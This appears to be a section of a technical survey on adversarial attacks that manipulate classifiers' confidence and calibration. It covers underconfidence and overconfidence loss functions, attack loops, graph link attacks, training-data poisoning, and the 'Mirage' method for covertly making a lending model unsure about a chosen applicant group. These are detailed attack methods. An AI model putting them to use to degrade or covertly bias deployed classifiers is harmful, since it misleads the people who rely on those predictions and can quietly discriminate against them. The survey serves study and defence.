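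*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends losses on logits, because logits change roughly linearly as the input changes, while a loss computed after the softmax can change exponentially. Even a method that uses only the sign of the gradient fails if the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

In confidence attacks, the hard case is lowering the confidence of a model that is almost certain. At $p_k = 0.999$, the gradient of $p_k$ is about 0.001, and taking the logarithm doesn't help because $1 - p_k$ is also 0.001. An attacker can avoid this by writing the target in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of $p_k/(1-p_k)$. Because the log-odds rise whenever $p_k$ rises, a confidence at or below t is the same thing as log-odds at or below those of t. The underconfidence hinge becomes

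$$\max\left(0,\; z_k - \log \sum_{j \neq k} e^{z_j} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

The slope of this loss in the logit of k is exactly 1 until the attack meets the target, however confident the model was at the start. This form is also derived here. It has the steady gradient of Carlini and Wagner's hinge and sets an exact confidence target, which κ doesn't provide.

### Four losses for lowering confidence

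The margin is one of several losses for the underconfidence attack. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack minimises $p_k$ itself on right answers, again on condition that the label stays the same. Ledda and colleagues use the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, in which every class has probability 1/K:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}$$

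Dang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's probabilities to the uniform distribution. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it simplifies to

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log \frac{p_j}{1/K} = \log K - H \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(\log p_i + H)$$

where H is the entropy. Minimising this loss is exactly the same as maximising entropy. Ledda and colleagues' loss is also a KL divergence plus the constant log K, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. Both have their minimum at the uniform distribution.

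The losses differ in how they get there. Take a four-class prediction of (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04). This table shows how hard each loss pushes each logit in a step of gradient descent, with a plus sign for a push upwards:

| Loss minimised | Class 1 (predicted) | Class 2 (runner-up) | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.35 | +0.30 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Confidence $p_k$ | −0.21 | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
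| KL divergence to uniform | −0.36 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Cross-entropy to uniform | −0.45 | +0.05 | +0.19 | +0.21 |

The margin loss puts almost all of the upward push on the runner-up class, while cross-entropy to the uniform distribution puts most of it on the least likely classes. KL divergence is between the two.

Cross-entropy to uniform also has the most reliable gradient, because it vanishes only when all classes are equal. If a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest equally among three other classes, the gradient with respect to the predicted class's logit is about 0.75 for cross-entropy, 0.008 for KL divergence and 0.001 for the margin. However, cross-entropy can fall substantially while confidence barely changes. With four classes, raising one class's probability from a billionth to a millionth lowers the loss by about 1.7 but changes the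 confidence by a millionth at most. An attacker who uses this loss should therefore judge the attack by the resulting confidence or entropy.

### Does a small margin mean low confidence?

The four-class prediction allows a test of Dang and colleagues' objection that a margin of zero doesn't guarantee the lowest possible confidence. Here are its starting point and three possible outcomes of an underconfidence attack, all with a margin of about zero (class 1 has to stay ahead by a hair to preserve the label):

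| Probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Entropy | KL to uniform | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04), the start | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| (0.44, 0.44, 0.07, 0.05) | 0.44 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 1.82 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

When the class probabilities reach (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0), the underconfidence attack has succeeded completely as measured by the margin. But entropy has fallen from 0.87 to 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), so the attack is an overconfidence attack by that measure, and a system that uses entropy will treat the prediction as more certain than before.

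The margin loss allows all three outcomes, but it doesn't necessarily lead to the worst of them. If gradient descent could move the four logits freely, minimising the margin would end with probabilities near (0.44, 0.44, 0.07, 0.05), where entropy has risen to 1.06. In a real network the logits can't move freely, since a change that makes a picture look more like the runner-up may also make it look less like every other class. How far entropy rises or falls therefore depends on the network and the input, so reports of margin attacks should include entropy.

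Minimising $p_k$ with the label preserved avoids this ambiguity in theory. If k has to be the most likely class and its probability is 1/K, all the other classes must have probability 1/K too. The hinge $\max(0, p_k - t)$ with t = 1/K is therefore zero only at the uniform distribution. In practice, the attack may stall before reaching that point. Near a tie, gradient descent on $p_k$ still raises the runner-up's probability, so most steps would flip the label, and the attacker has to find changes that lower the probabilities of both leading classes at once. KL divergence and cross-entropy to uniform push both probabilities down whenever the two classes are tied above 1/K, which is a stronger reason to use them than where their minimum lies.

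Dang and colleagues' other complaint is that minimising the margin changes the top two probabilities at a constant rate, however close they are, so the runner-up easily overtakes. In terms of logits it is slightly worse than that. The gradient of the margin is

$$\frac{\partial (p_k - p_r)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\,(1 - p_k + p_r) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial (p_k - p_r)}{\partial z_r} = -p_r\,(1 + p_k - p_r)$$

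As the attack moves from the starting point to the tie at 0.44, the push on class 1 grows from 0.35 to 0.44 and the push on class 2 grows from 0.30 to 0.44, so the attack is strongest at the point where it should stop. An attacker can take smaller steps near the tie when changing an image, but on a graph the smallest step is a single link.

### Checking the explanation of the KL gradient

Dang and colleagues argue that their KL loss makes label flips less likely, and they explain this with its gradient. In their version, each class's probability has the coefficient

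$$\log(K p_j) + 1$$

and they say that a class with low probability has a small coefficient and so has little influence on the loss. This isn't right as it stands. In the four-class example the coefficients are 2.03, 0.78, −0.43 and −0.83, so the least likely class has a larger coefficient in absolute terms than the runner-up. The coefficient is zero at $p_j = 1/(Ke)$, which is about 0.09 with four classes, and below that it becomes more and more negative without limit.

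The "+1" also has no effect. Probabilities always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero, and adding the same constant to every coefficient doesn't change the gradient. The size of a single coefficient is therefore a poor measure of a class's influence. The gradient with respect to the logits, $p_i(\log p_i + H)$, doesn't have this problem. It goes to zero as $p_i$ goes to zero, so the logit of a class with almost no probability gets almost no push.

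The conclusion about label flips still holds, but for a different reason. When the top two classes are tied, their coefficients are equal, and so are their logit gradients, so the KL loss doesn't tend to raise one at the expense of the other. With the margin loss, the coefficients stay at +1 and −1 up to the tie and past it.

By the same formula, the gradient of the KL loss also fades near (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0), because at that point $\log p_i + H$ is zero for the two leading classes and $p_i$ is zero for the others. At (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.0005, 0.0005), the gradient on each logit has a magnitude of only about 0.003, compared with 0.25 for cross-entropy to uniform. An attack that reaches such a near tie by another route can get stuck there.

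### Keeping the label with cross-entropy

Changing a single link can flip the predicted label even with the KL loss, so Dang and colleagues use two losses. They minimise the KL loss while the label is unchanged, and after a flip they minimise $-\log p_k$ until class k is again the most probable. This is an alternative to the hinge penalty, which starts to act before a flip if it has a buffer. The paper's text describes restoring the originally predicted class, but the printed condition for switching compares the current prediction with the true class. The two classes are the same only when the original prediction was right. If it was wrong, an attack that followed the printed condition would start by correcting the model's mistake.

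Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, combine both aims in one smooth loss. They add the cross-entropy to the true class G and the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, with a weight λ on the second term:

$$L = -\log p_G - \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_j$$

Its gradient in the logit of class i is $(1+\lambda)\,p_i - \lambda/K$, with a further −1 if i is the true class. Setting this to zero gives the minimum:

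$$p_G = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1+\lambda} \qquad\qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda/K}{1+\lambda} \;\text{ for every other class}$$

The loss is convex in the logits, although the paper calls it concave, so the point is a minimum. There, the true class's probability exceeds that of every other class by $1/(1+\lambda)$. With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class gets 0.25 and each of the others gets 0.083. A larger λ lowers the target confidence but also shrinks this margin, and since an attack only gets near the minimum, Cheng and colleagues warn that the margin can disappear.

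An attacker without the true labels can put the predicted class k in place of G. The weight then works as a target confidence. Solving the formula for λ shows that a target of t needs

$$\lambda = \frac{1 - t}{t - 1/K}$$

With four classes and a target of 0.5, λ is 2, and the attack aims for a probability of 0.50 for the predicted class and 0.167 for each of the others. The hinge loss $\max(0, p_k - 0.5)$ is zero for any label-preserving prediction with confidence at or below 0.5, including a near tie close to (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0). The smooth loss has only one minimum, so it doesn't go flat before the attack reaches its target, and that minimum preserves the label. However, the attacker may use some of the budget to even out the other classes, which doesn't help if the victim uses only the confidence.

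### Losses for several networks

A deep ensemble needs a loss on the combined output. Ledda and colleagues, in 2023, wrote the general problem as minimising $\gamma \cdot U(x + \delta)$ within the budget, where U is any measure of uncertainty, γ = 1 gives the overconfidence attack and γ = −1 the underconfidence attack. Their minimum variance attack uses the disagreement between S networks as U:

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{p}_s \cdot \mathbf{p}_s \;-\; \bar{\mathbf{p}} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{p}}$$

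Here $\mathbf{p}_s$ is the list of probabilities from network s, and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$ is the average list. If three networks are sure of "cat" and two are sure of "dog", the average is (0.6, 0.4) and the loss is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. If all five networks give both classes 0.5, as in the earlier example, the loss is already zero, so the attack does nothing.

The stabilising attack minimises $-\log \bar{p}_k$, the cross-entropy of the average prediction to its most likely class, $k$. The average can reach 1 only if every network gives that class a probability of 1, and then the variance and the entropy are both zero. The attack adapts an earlier one that pushed the average towards the most likely wrong class. In that attack, the variance rises until the prediction flips and only then falls. An attacker who doesn't care whether the prediction is right can avoid this rise by targeting the class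 that is already most likely.

### Two traps with signs

Ledda and colleagues (2024) explain that an overconfidence attack minimises uncertainty and an underconfidence attack maximises it. The formula directly below that explanation reverses this, with the arg max of the uncertainty labelled as the overconfidence attack and the arg min as the underconfidence attack. This appears to be a slip, because the cross-entropy losses later in the paper and its definition of the lower and upper limits of uncertainty both match the explanation. Code based on that formula would run each attack in the wrong direction.

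The symbol γ can also be confusing, because γ = 1 has opposite effects in two formulations. In the 2023 paper, γ multiplies uncertainty, so minimising the loss with γ = 1 raises confidence. In the 2024 paper's restatement of Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, γ multiplies the confidence $p_k$, so minimising the loss with γ = 1 lowers confidence.

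## How are the attacks carried out on different kinds of classifier?

An attacker can use a loss function to compare altered inputs, but the way to search for good ones depends on the classifier. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but can only add or remove whole links in a graph. An attack on a deep ensemble needs one perturbation that works on several networks at once. Some attackers interfere with the model's training instead of altering its input.

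### Single image classifiers

Obadinma and colleagues run all four of their attacks with the same loop, their Algorithm 1:

1. Submit the original image, and record the predicted class and the loss.
2. Propose a change to the current image that stays within the perturbation budget.
3. Submit the changed image. Keep it if the loss has fallen and the predicted class is still the original one, and otherwise go back to the previous image.
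4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss reaches its target or the iterations run out.

Suppose an attacker wants to lower the confidence of the cat picture, which starts at 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox, with an underconfidence loss of 0.42. Three proposals might go like this:

| Proposal | Cat, dog, fox | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.28, 0.12 | 0.32 | Keep |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | −0.05 | Discard, because the prediction is now "dog" |
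| 3 | 0.50, 0.41, 0.09 | 0.09 | Keep |

The attacker keeps only images with the original predicted class, so accuracy stays the same whenever the search stops. At worst, the attacker ends up with the unaltered image. But the search is greedy, so it can't accept a slightly worse image on the way to a much better one, or pass through another predicted class and return.

In the black-box version of the loop, Obadinma and colleagues generate each proposed change with Square Attack, a random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020. It picks a random position in the image and changes a square patch there by roughly the full budget. Each proposal takes one query, and the attacker needs to see the probabilities, because the predicted class alone doesn't show whether the loss has fallen. The images are 224 by 224 pixels. At the default setting, the first squares cover 5% of the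 image, so they measure about 50 pixels on each side, and later squares are smaller.

Obadinma and colleagues made two changes to Square Attack. They removed its initial step, which perturbs the whole image, because it often changed the predicted class. They also cut the number of iterations from the default of 10,000 to 1,000, since an attacker who doesn't need to change the label needs fewer.

The white-box version uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues with a smaller step size α:

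$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}\left(x_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t)\right)\right)$$

The minus sign is used because the attacker wants to reduce the loss L. The projection Proj returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to that limit. Obadinma and colleagues take ten steps with α = 5/255, or about 0.02, and ε = 0.05, so a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit at the third step.

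Preserving the label is harder with PGD than with random search. A PGD step changes almost every pixel and can easily overshoot the boundary between two classes. Obadinma and colleagues report that blocking such steps often works poorly because it blocks too many of them. One likely reason is that a blocked step leaves the image and its gradient unchanged, so PGD proposes the same step again, whereas Square Attack draws a new square.

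The attacks drop part of each update. The dropout rate that worked best was 0.95 for underconfidence attacks and 0.2 for overconfidence attacks. If the rate is the fraction dropped, as is usual, the underconfidence attack changes only about 7,500 of the 150,528 values in an image at each step. A lower rate makes sense for overconfidence attacks because they move away from the decision boundary and can safely take most of each step.

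### Models that average many predictions

Monte Carlo dropout, which Feinman and colleagues used in their detector, averages the outputs of many passes through a network, each with different random units switched off. The attacker can't know which units will be off when the target network makes its prediction, so the perturbation has to work across many random versions of the network. Ledda and colleagues therefore compute each gradient from 30 passes. They take 150 PGD steps and then measure the uncertainty with 100 passes.

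They compare the minimum-variance and stabilising attacks with what they call the auto-target attack, an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner that pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class.

The stabilising attack's loss only pushes the average towards the most likely class, but this also limits the variance. In the variance formula given earlier, $\mathbf{p}_s \cdot \mathbf{p}_s$ is at most 1 and $\bar{\mathbf{p}} \cdot \bar{\mathbf{p}}$ is at least $\bar{p}_k^{\,2}$, so

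$$\text{variance} \;\leq\; 1 - \bar{p}_k^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability of the most likely class. When that average is 0.9, the variance can't exceed 0.19, and at 0.99 it can't exceed 0.02. A high average leaves no room for disagreement.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Ledda and colleagues attacked networks trained with dropout and networks that had dropout added only after training, using perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. On both kinds of network, the stabilising attack lowered variance and entropy more than the other two attacks did. The auto-target attack was less efficient at first because the forward passes disagree more while only some of them have crossed the class boundary.

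How uncertain the model is about the attacked image depends partly on which image the attacker saves. An ordinary attack saves an image once the model misclassifies it, and that image may be close to the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. When Ledda and colleagues instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty, uncertainty fell consistently as the budget grew.

Deep ensembles were less robust than networks trained with dropout. At a budget of 8/255, every attack reduced the variance of a five-network ensemble to around 0.000001 and that of the dropout networks to around 0.0001, though both had started at similar levels. Ledda and colleagues call ensembles the least robust method they tested and suggest that more than five networks might help. Ensembles are probably easier to attack because the attacker faces the same five networks at every step, while dropout keeps changing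 the network. But a variance of 0.0001 means a spread of only about 0.01 in the probabilities, so the attacks left very little uncertainty in either method on these images.

Ledda and colleagues also tested inputs that a model should reject. They gave networks trained on CIFAR-10 a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 CIFAR-100 images, whose classes were not in the training data. Any prediction on a CIFAR-100 image is wrong, so a network that rejects nothing can classify at most 40% of the mixture correctly. Rejecting the most uncertain inputs raises accuracy on the rest if those inputs are the CIFAR-100 images.

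This worked adequately before the attack, but the benefit shrank as the attacker perturbed the unfamiliar images more strongly. Eventually the models refused familiar images before unfamiliar ones. Networks trained with dropout were more robust than the other methods on this test, particularly against the minimum-variance attack.

### Distance as uncertainty

Running a network many times is slow, so some methods estimate uncertainty in a single pass. Dirichlet-based models are one example, and Dang and colleagues credit Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) with being the first to attack them.

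Another is Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ). A DUQ network converts an image into a list of numbers called features and learns a typical point, or centroid, for each class. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and treats the distance to that centroid as its uncertainty. It measures closeness with a kernel, which in its basic form is

$$K(f(x), e_c) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

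where f(x) is the feature list, $e_c$ the centroid of class c, and σ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance.

The overconfidence attack on DUQ moves the features towards the nearest centroid. Ledda and colleagues write this as minimising K, which they describe as a distance. The kernel above is largest when the distance is zero, so an attacker who uses the kernel directly has to maximise it.

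An ordinary attack on DUQ is also an overconfidence attack. Once the features are close to a wrong centroid, the prediction is wrong and the uncertainty is low, so the attacker needs no extra perturbation to hide the mistake. Ledda and colleagues found DUQ less robust than the averaging methods to attacks that target the prediction and the uncertainty together.

On the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, small perturbations quickly made DUQ's uncertainty less useful, but larger ones didn't reduce accuracy to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may start too far from any centroid for the attacker to bring them close. The attack may also have been too short to do more damage. It took ten steps of 0.001, which can change a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, so it couldn't have used the larger budgets unless it started from an already perturbed image.

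### Pixel-by-pixel predictions

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as "dog" or "background", to every pixel and can also give an uncertainty for each pixel. Ledda and colleagues attacked such a network on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. They added dropout to the trained network to measure variance.

The minimum-variance attack lowered the variance overall but had less effect along the edges of objects. The predicted class has to change abruptly there, and Ledda and colleagues think this makes edges inherently uncertain.

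One attack on segmentation models removes the edges between predicted regions by pushing every pixel towards the same class. The best choice is usually the class that already covers most of the image, typically the background, because fewer pixels have to change. This attack lowered variance and entropy across the whole image. Pushing the pixels towards a wrong label changed a large region of the prediction but didn't reduce uncertainty as much.

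The only published evidence for this is two example images. The attack is also far from label-preserving, since it erases the object from the prediction. A doctor who received a confident prediction with no tumour outlined might miss the tumour, but anyone who could see it in the scan would notice the missing outline.

All of these experiments were overconfidence attacks. Ledda and colleagues left tests of the underconfidence attack to future work.

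### Graphs, where the smallest step is a whole link

A graph neural network classifies a node, such as a bank account, partly by combining information from its neighbours. If a node has three neighbours and the network averages their information, one new neighbour supplies a quarter of the average. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, a new link that moves 0.03 from the first to the second changes the predicted label.

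To choose which link to add or remove, an attacker can treat the graph as a table with 1 for each pair of linked nodes and 0 for every other pair. The gradient of the loss with respect to an entry estimates how changing that entry would affect the loss. The Fast Gradient Attack, which Dang and colleagues use as their baseline, changes the link with the largest estimated effect and then repeats the process. The estimate can be inaccurate because it assumes a small change, while adding or removing a link changes the entry by 1.

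Dang and colleagues make three changes to the search. The first is the switching loss described earlier, which lets the search cross a class boundary and return, something Algorithm 1 can't do.

They also rerank the links by how likely each is to flip the label. For a change $\Delta A_{ij}$ to the link between nodes i and j, they estimate the margin that would remain:

$$R = (p_k - p_r) + \frac{\partial (p_k - p_r)}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij}$$

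A negative R predicts a flip. Each link's score is the predicted fall in the loss multiplied by R. Here are three possible links for a node with a margin of 0.20:

| Link | Predicted fall in loss | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

Link A would reduce the loss most, but its negative R puts it last. Link C scores slightly higher than link B, despite having half the effect on the loss, because it would widen the margin. The score therefore favours cautious changes, even though an underconfidence attack ultimately needs a small margin. The formula also gives a positive score to any link predicted both to raise the loss and to flip the label, because it multiplies two negative numbers. An implementation should exclude such links.

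The third change is beam search, which follows several altered graphs instead of keeping only the best link at each step. With a beam width of five, the attacker takes the five most promising graphs found so far, tries five links on each, and adds the resulting graphs to a queue ordered by confidence. A link that looks second best at first can lead to a better result later. Over five steps, this produces at most 105 altered graphs, while trying five links on every graph would produce 3,125 at the last step alone.

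Dang and colleagues tested the underconfidence attack on 100 nodes. Their attacker had white-box access but could change only the links attached to the target node, as a fraudster might control only one account's transactions.

| Method | Runtime (seconds) | Successful attacks | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 2.10 | 100 of 100 | −0.237 |
| IGA, an iterative gradient method | 15,921 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
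| Fast Gradient Attack | 4.91 | 76 of 100 | −0.285 |
| Dang and colleagues' method | 9.54 | 100 of 100 | −0.364 |

The success rate alone isn't impressive, since changing random links also succeeded every time. Random changes also lowered confidence by about two thirds as much as the full method. The comparison with the Fast Gradient Attack depends on how its average confidence reduction treats its 24 failures, which Dang and colleagues don't specify. If failures count as zero, the Fast Gradient Attack lowered confidence by about 0.375 on the nodes where it worked, slightly more than the full method. If the average excludes failures, its mean reduction over all 100 nodes was about 0.217, less than that of random changes.

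In the measured comparison, Dang and colleagues' method took about twice as long as the baseline. They argue that the two take about the same time on large graphs, but their own complexity formula doesn't support this, because it multiplies the number of passes through the network by the beam width.

They also tested the parts of the method separately. On PubMed, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, they attacked a model calibrated with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. The baseline attack gave an ECE of 0.0743. Adding the KL loss, reranking and the switching loss left it at 0.0737, and adding beam search raised it to 0.1347, so the whole improvement came from beam search. On Cora, another citation network, the KL loss had more effect, raising ECE from 0.0478 to 0.0726 by itself. The complete method reached 0.0890.

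### Changing the model instead of the input

All the attacks described so far need access to the input at prediction time, but an attacker who can influence training can leave that input unchanged. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng et al., 2022) describes an attack that made models confident about unfamiliar inputs they would otherwise have rejected.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) made this kind of attack more precise in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*. Poisoning means tampering with the training data. The attacker chooses one unfamiliar input and prepares training examples that, according to Obadinma and colleagues, create a region of high confidence around that input. For instance, a network that sorts animals might confidently classify a particular picture of a lorry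 as a dog.

The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so checking the labels will reveal nothing wrong. The model's overall performance doesn't drop either. Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on several image collections and on a system that detects misinformation about COVID-19. Unlike an attacker who perturbs an input, one who poisons the training data has to know before training which input will matter.

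Poisoning can also target conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes intended to include the true one with a chosen probability. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, the attacker manipulates these sets while keeping the labels correct.

The attacker may also be the model's owner. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting its members. The lender trains the model to be unsure about them, then uses that uncertainty as a pretext for sending them through a long review. Earlier work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) considered outside attackers who poison training data so that a model refers too many cases to people.

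Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can build such a model by hand. Extra neurons detect whether an input's features fall within chosen ranges, such as an age bracket, and add fixed amounts to the logits only when they do. Fine control takes many neurons, so the practical version, called Mirage, fine-tunes an existing model. Outside the chosen region, it uses the ordinary training loss. Inside, it uses the KL divergence between the model's output and a nearly uniform target:

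$$t_y = b + \frac{1-b}{K} \qquad\qquad t_j = \frac{1-b}{K} \;\text{ for every other class}$$

Here y is the true class and b is the lead that class keeps over the others. The smooth loss of Cheng and colleagues reaches its minimum at the same target, with b equal to 1/(1 + λ). Cheng and colleagues reach this target by changing the input, while Mirage changes the weights.

Values of b between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well. For a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, Rabanser and colleagues set b to 0.2, which makes the target confidence 0.6 when there are two classes. The group they chose was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan.

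Mirage lowered confidence in the chosen region in every experiment, with almost no effect on accuracy:

| Data | Region the owner chose | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | The applicants described above | 2.16% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.39% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 |
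| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.92% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.00% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 |

Accuracy inside the region hardly changed either. For the loan applicants, it went from 93.61% to 93.73%, even though the model gave low confidence scores to its predictions about them.

In the willow result, ECE rose by 0.116, which is more than changes to willows alone could cause. Willows make up 1% of the images, and changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can change ECE by at most 0.02, even if some of them move to different bins. Either the fine-tuning also changed the classifier's confidence on many other images, or the two ECE figures were measured on different mixtures of images. In the other three rows, the chosen region is large enough to account for the increase.

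## How far do the attacks move confidence, and which direction is easier?

Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues attacked an image classifier with an average confidence of 0.916. Their underconfidence attack lowered it to 0.465, while their overconfidence attack could only raise it to 0.996 because confidence cannot exceed 1. The same ceiling limits how much an overconfidence attack can increase the ECE.

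### What a perfect attack would do

Suppose a model has K classes and accuracy q, and the attacker always achieves exactly the confidence the attack aims for without changing any label.

A perfect overconfidence attack raises every confidence to 1. All predictions then fall into one bin with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of q. A perfect underconfidence attack lowers every confidence to 1/K, which again leaves one bin with an accuracy of q. Together with the bound for maximum miscalibration derived earlier, this gives

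$$\text{ECE}_{\text{over}} = 1 - q \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{under}} = q - \frac{1}{K} \qquad \text{ECE}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For a model with 100 classes and an accuracy of 0.95, the three values are 0.05, 0.94 and 0.99. Higher accuracy reduces the first and increases the second. These two are equal at an accuracy of (1 + 1/K)/2, and above that accuracy a perfect underconfidence attack produces the larger ECE. It may still be less harmful than an overconfidence attack, because one confident mistake can do more harm than many unnecessary checks.

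Only the value for maximum miscalibration is an upper bound on every attack. The other two are the ECEs a model has after a fully successful attack, and its ECE can be higher before or during the attack.

### How close the attacks came

Obadinma and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 classes) or a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They attacked 500 test images from each dataset with their black-box method, using an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and up to 1,000 iterations. They computed ECE with 15 bins and averaged the results over three training runs.

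Here are the results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was 0.881:

| Attack | Average confidence | ECE | ECE of a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.871 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | about 0.39 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.991 |

The overconfidence attack was nearly complete, with an average confidence of 0.996. Its ECE of 0.124 is slightly above the value for a perfect attack. At that confidence, the ECE is consistent with an accuracy of about 0.872, which differs from the published accuracy by four or five images in 500.

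The maximum miscalibration attack fell well short of its bound, and almost all of the shortfall came from the right answers. Since the overconfidence attack left an average confidence of 0.996, the wrong answers (11.9% of the total) must have averaged at least 0.97. The maximum miscalibration attack treats wrong answers the same way, so the right answers must have averaged about 0.44 to give an overall average of 0.502. That is far above the 0.01 of a perfect attack.

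Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations. The stopping rule seems a more likely cause, because the median attack finished after only about 42 queries and the rule can end the search at a near tie, with a confidence of about one half. Confidence can fall much lower without changing the predicted class. In one example chosen by Cheng and colleagues, their attack left a picture of a Samoyed dog correctly classified at a confidence of 2.3%, with a budget of only 0.03.

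The ECE of 0.540 for the underconfidence attack is hard to explain. Accuracy minus average confidence is only 0.416, and ECE can exceed that difference only if some bins are overconfident. To reach 0.540, the wrong answers would need an average confidence of at least 0.52, even if none of them shared a bin with a right answer. An attack that stops near a tie should leave that confidence at 0.5 or less, so the fall in average confidence is a more dependable measurement than the ECE.

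The random confidence attack also did more damage than random targets should cause. If the targets were truly random, every bin would have an accuracy of about 0.881, and the average distance from a random target would be about 0.39. The observed 0.558 is probably higher because the exact-match stopping rule lets most searches run past the target to a tie or to near certainty. The median number of queries supports this explanation, since it was 42.7 for both the random confidence attack and the underconfidence attack, and stopping partway down should have taken fewer.

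The other five combinations of model and data show the same pattern:

| Model and data | Accuracy | Average confidence: before, over, under | ECE: before, over, under, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.936, 0.992, 0.605 | 0.035, 0.028, 0.361, 0.397 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.980, 0.998, 0.591 | 0.019, 0.029, 0.396, 0.419 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.882, 0.974, 0.404 | 0.064, 0.043, 0.572, 0.616 |
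| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.825, 0.881, 0.536 | 0.137, 0.081, 0.426, 0.415 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.922, 0.976, 0.498 | 0.040, 0.029, 0.459, 0.519 |

On traffic signs, the ResNet-50 was right 97.2% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. The underconfidence attack cut its average confidence from 0.980 to 0.591, using a median of 103 queries per image. This gave an ECE of 0.396, compared with 0.949 for a perfect attack. The overconfidence attack gave an ECE of 0.029, about the highest possible with so few wrong answers.

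### Why overconfidence attacks can improve ECE

The overconfidence attack lowered ECE in four of the six combinations. All four models started out underconfident, so raising their confidence at first brought it closer to their accuracy, as with the ViT on CIFAR-100 discussed earlier.

The overconfidence attack lowered that ViT's ECE from 0.064 to 0.043, whereas a perfect one would have raised it to 0.065. A weaker version, which used an $L_2$ budget, raised the average confidence only to 0.958 and left an ECE of 0.022. Judged by ECE alone, both actual attacks appear to have helped the model, the weaker one more.

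The attack also raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers. At an accuracy of 0.935, the model gives about 14 right answers for every wrong one, so the improvement on the right answers dominates the average. Obadinma and colleagues note that overconfidence attacks harm calibration more in less accurate models.

### The same distance in each direction

The main experiment doesn't show which direction takes more effort. On ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100, the overconfidence attack took 16 queries on average and the underconfidence attack took 74, but the median for overconfidence was a single query. Most predictions were probably above 0.99 already, so their confidence didn't need to be raised.

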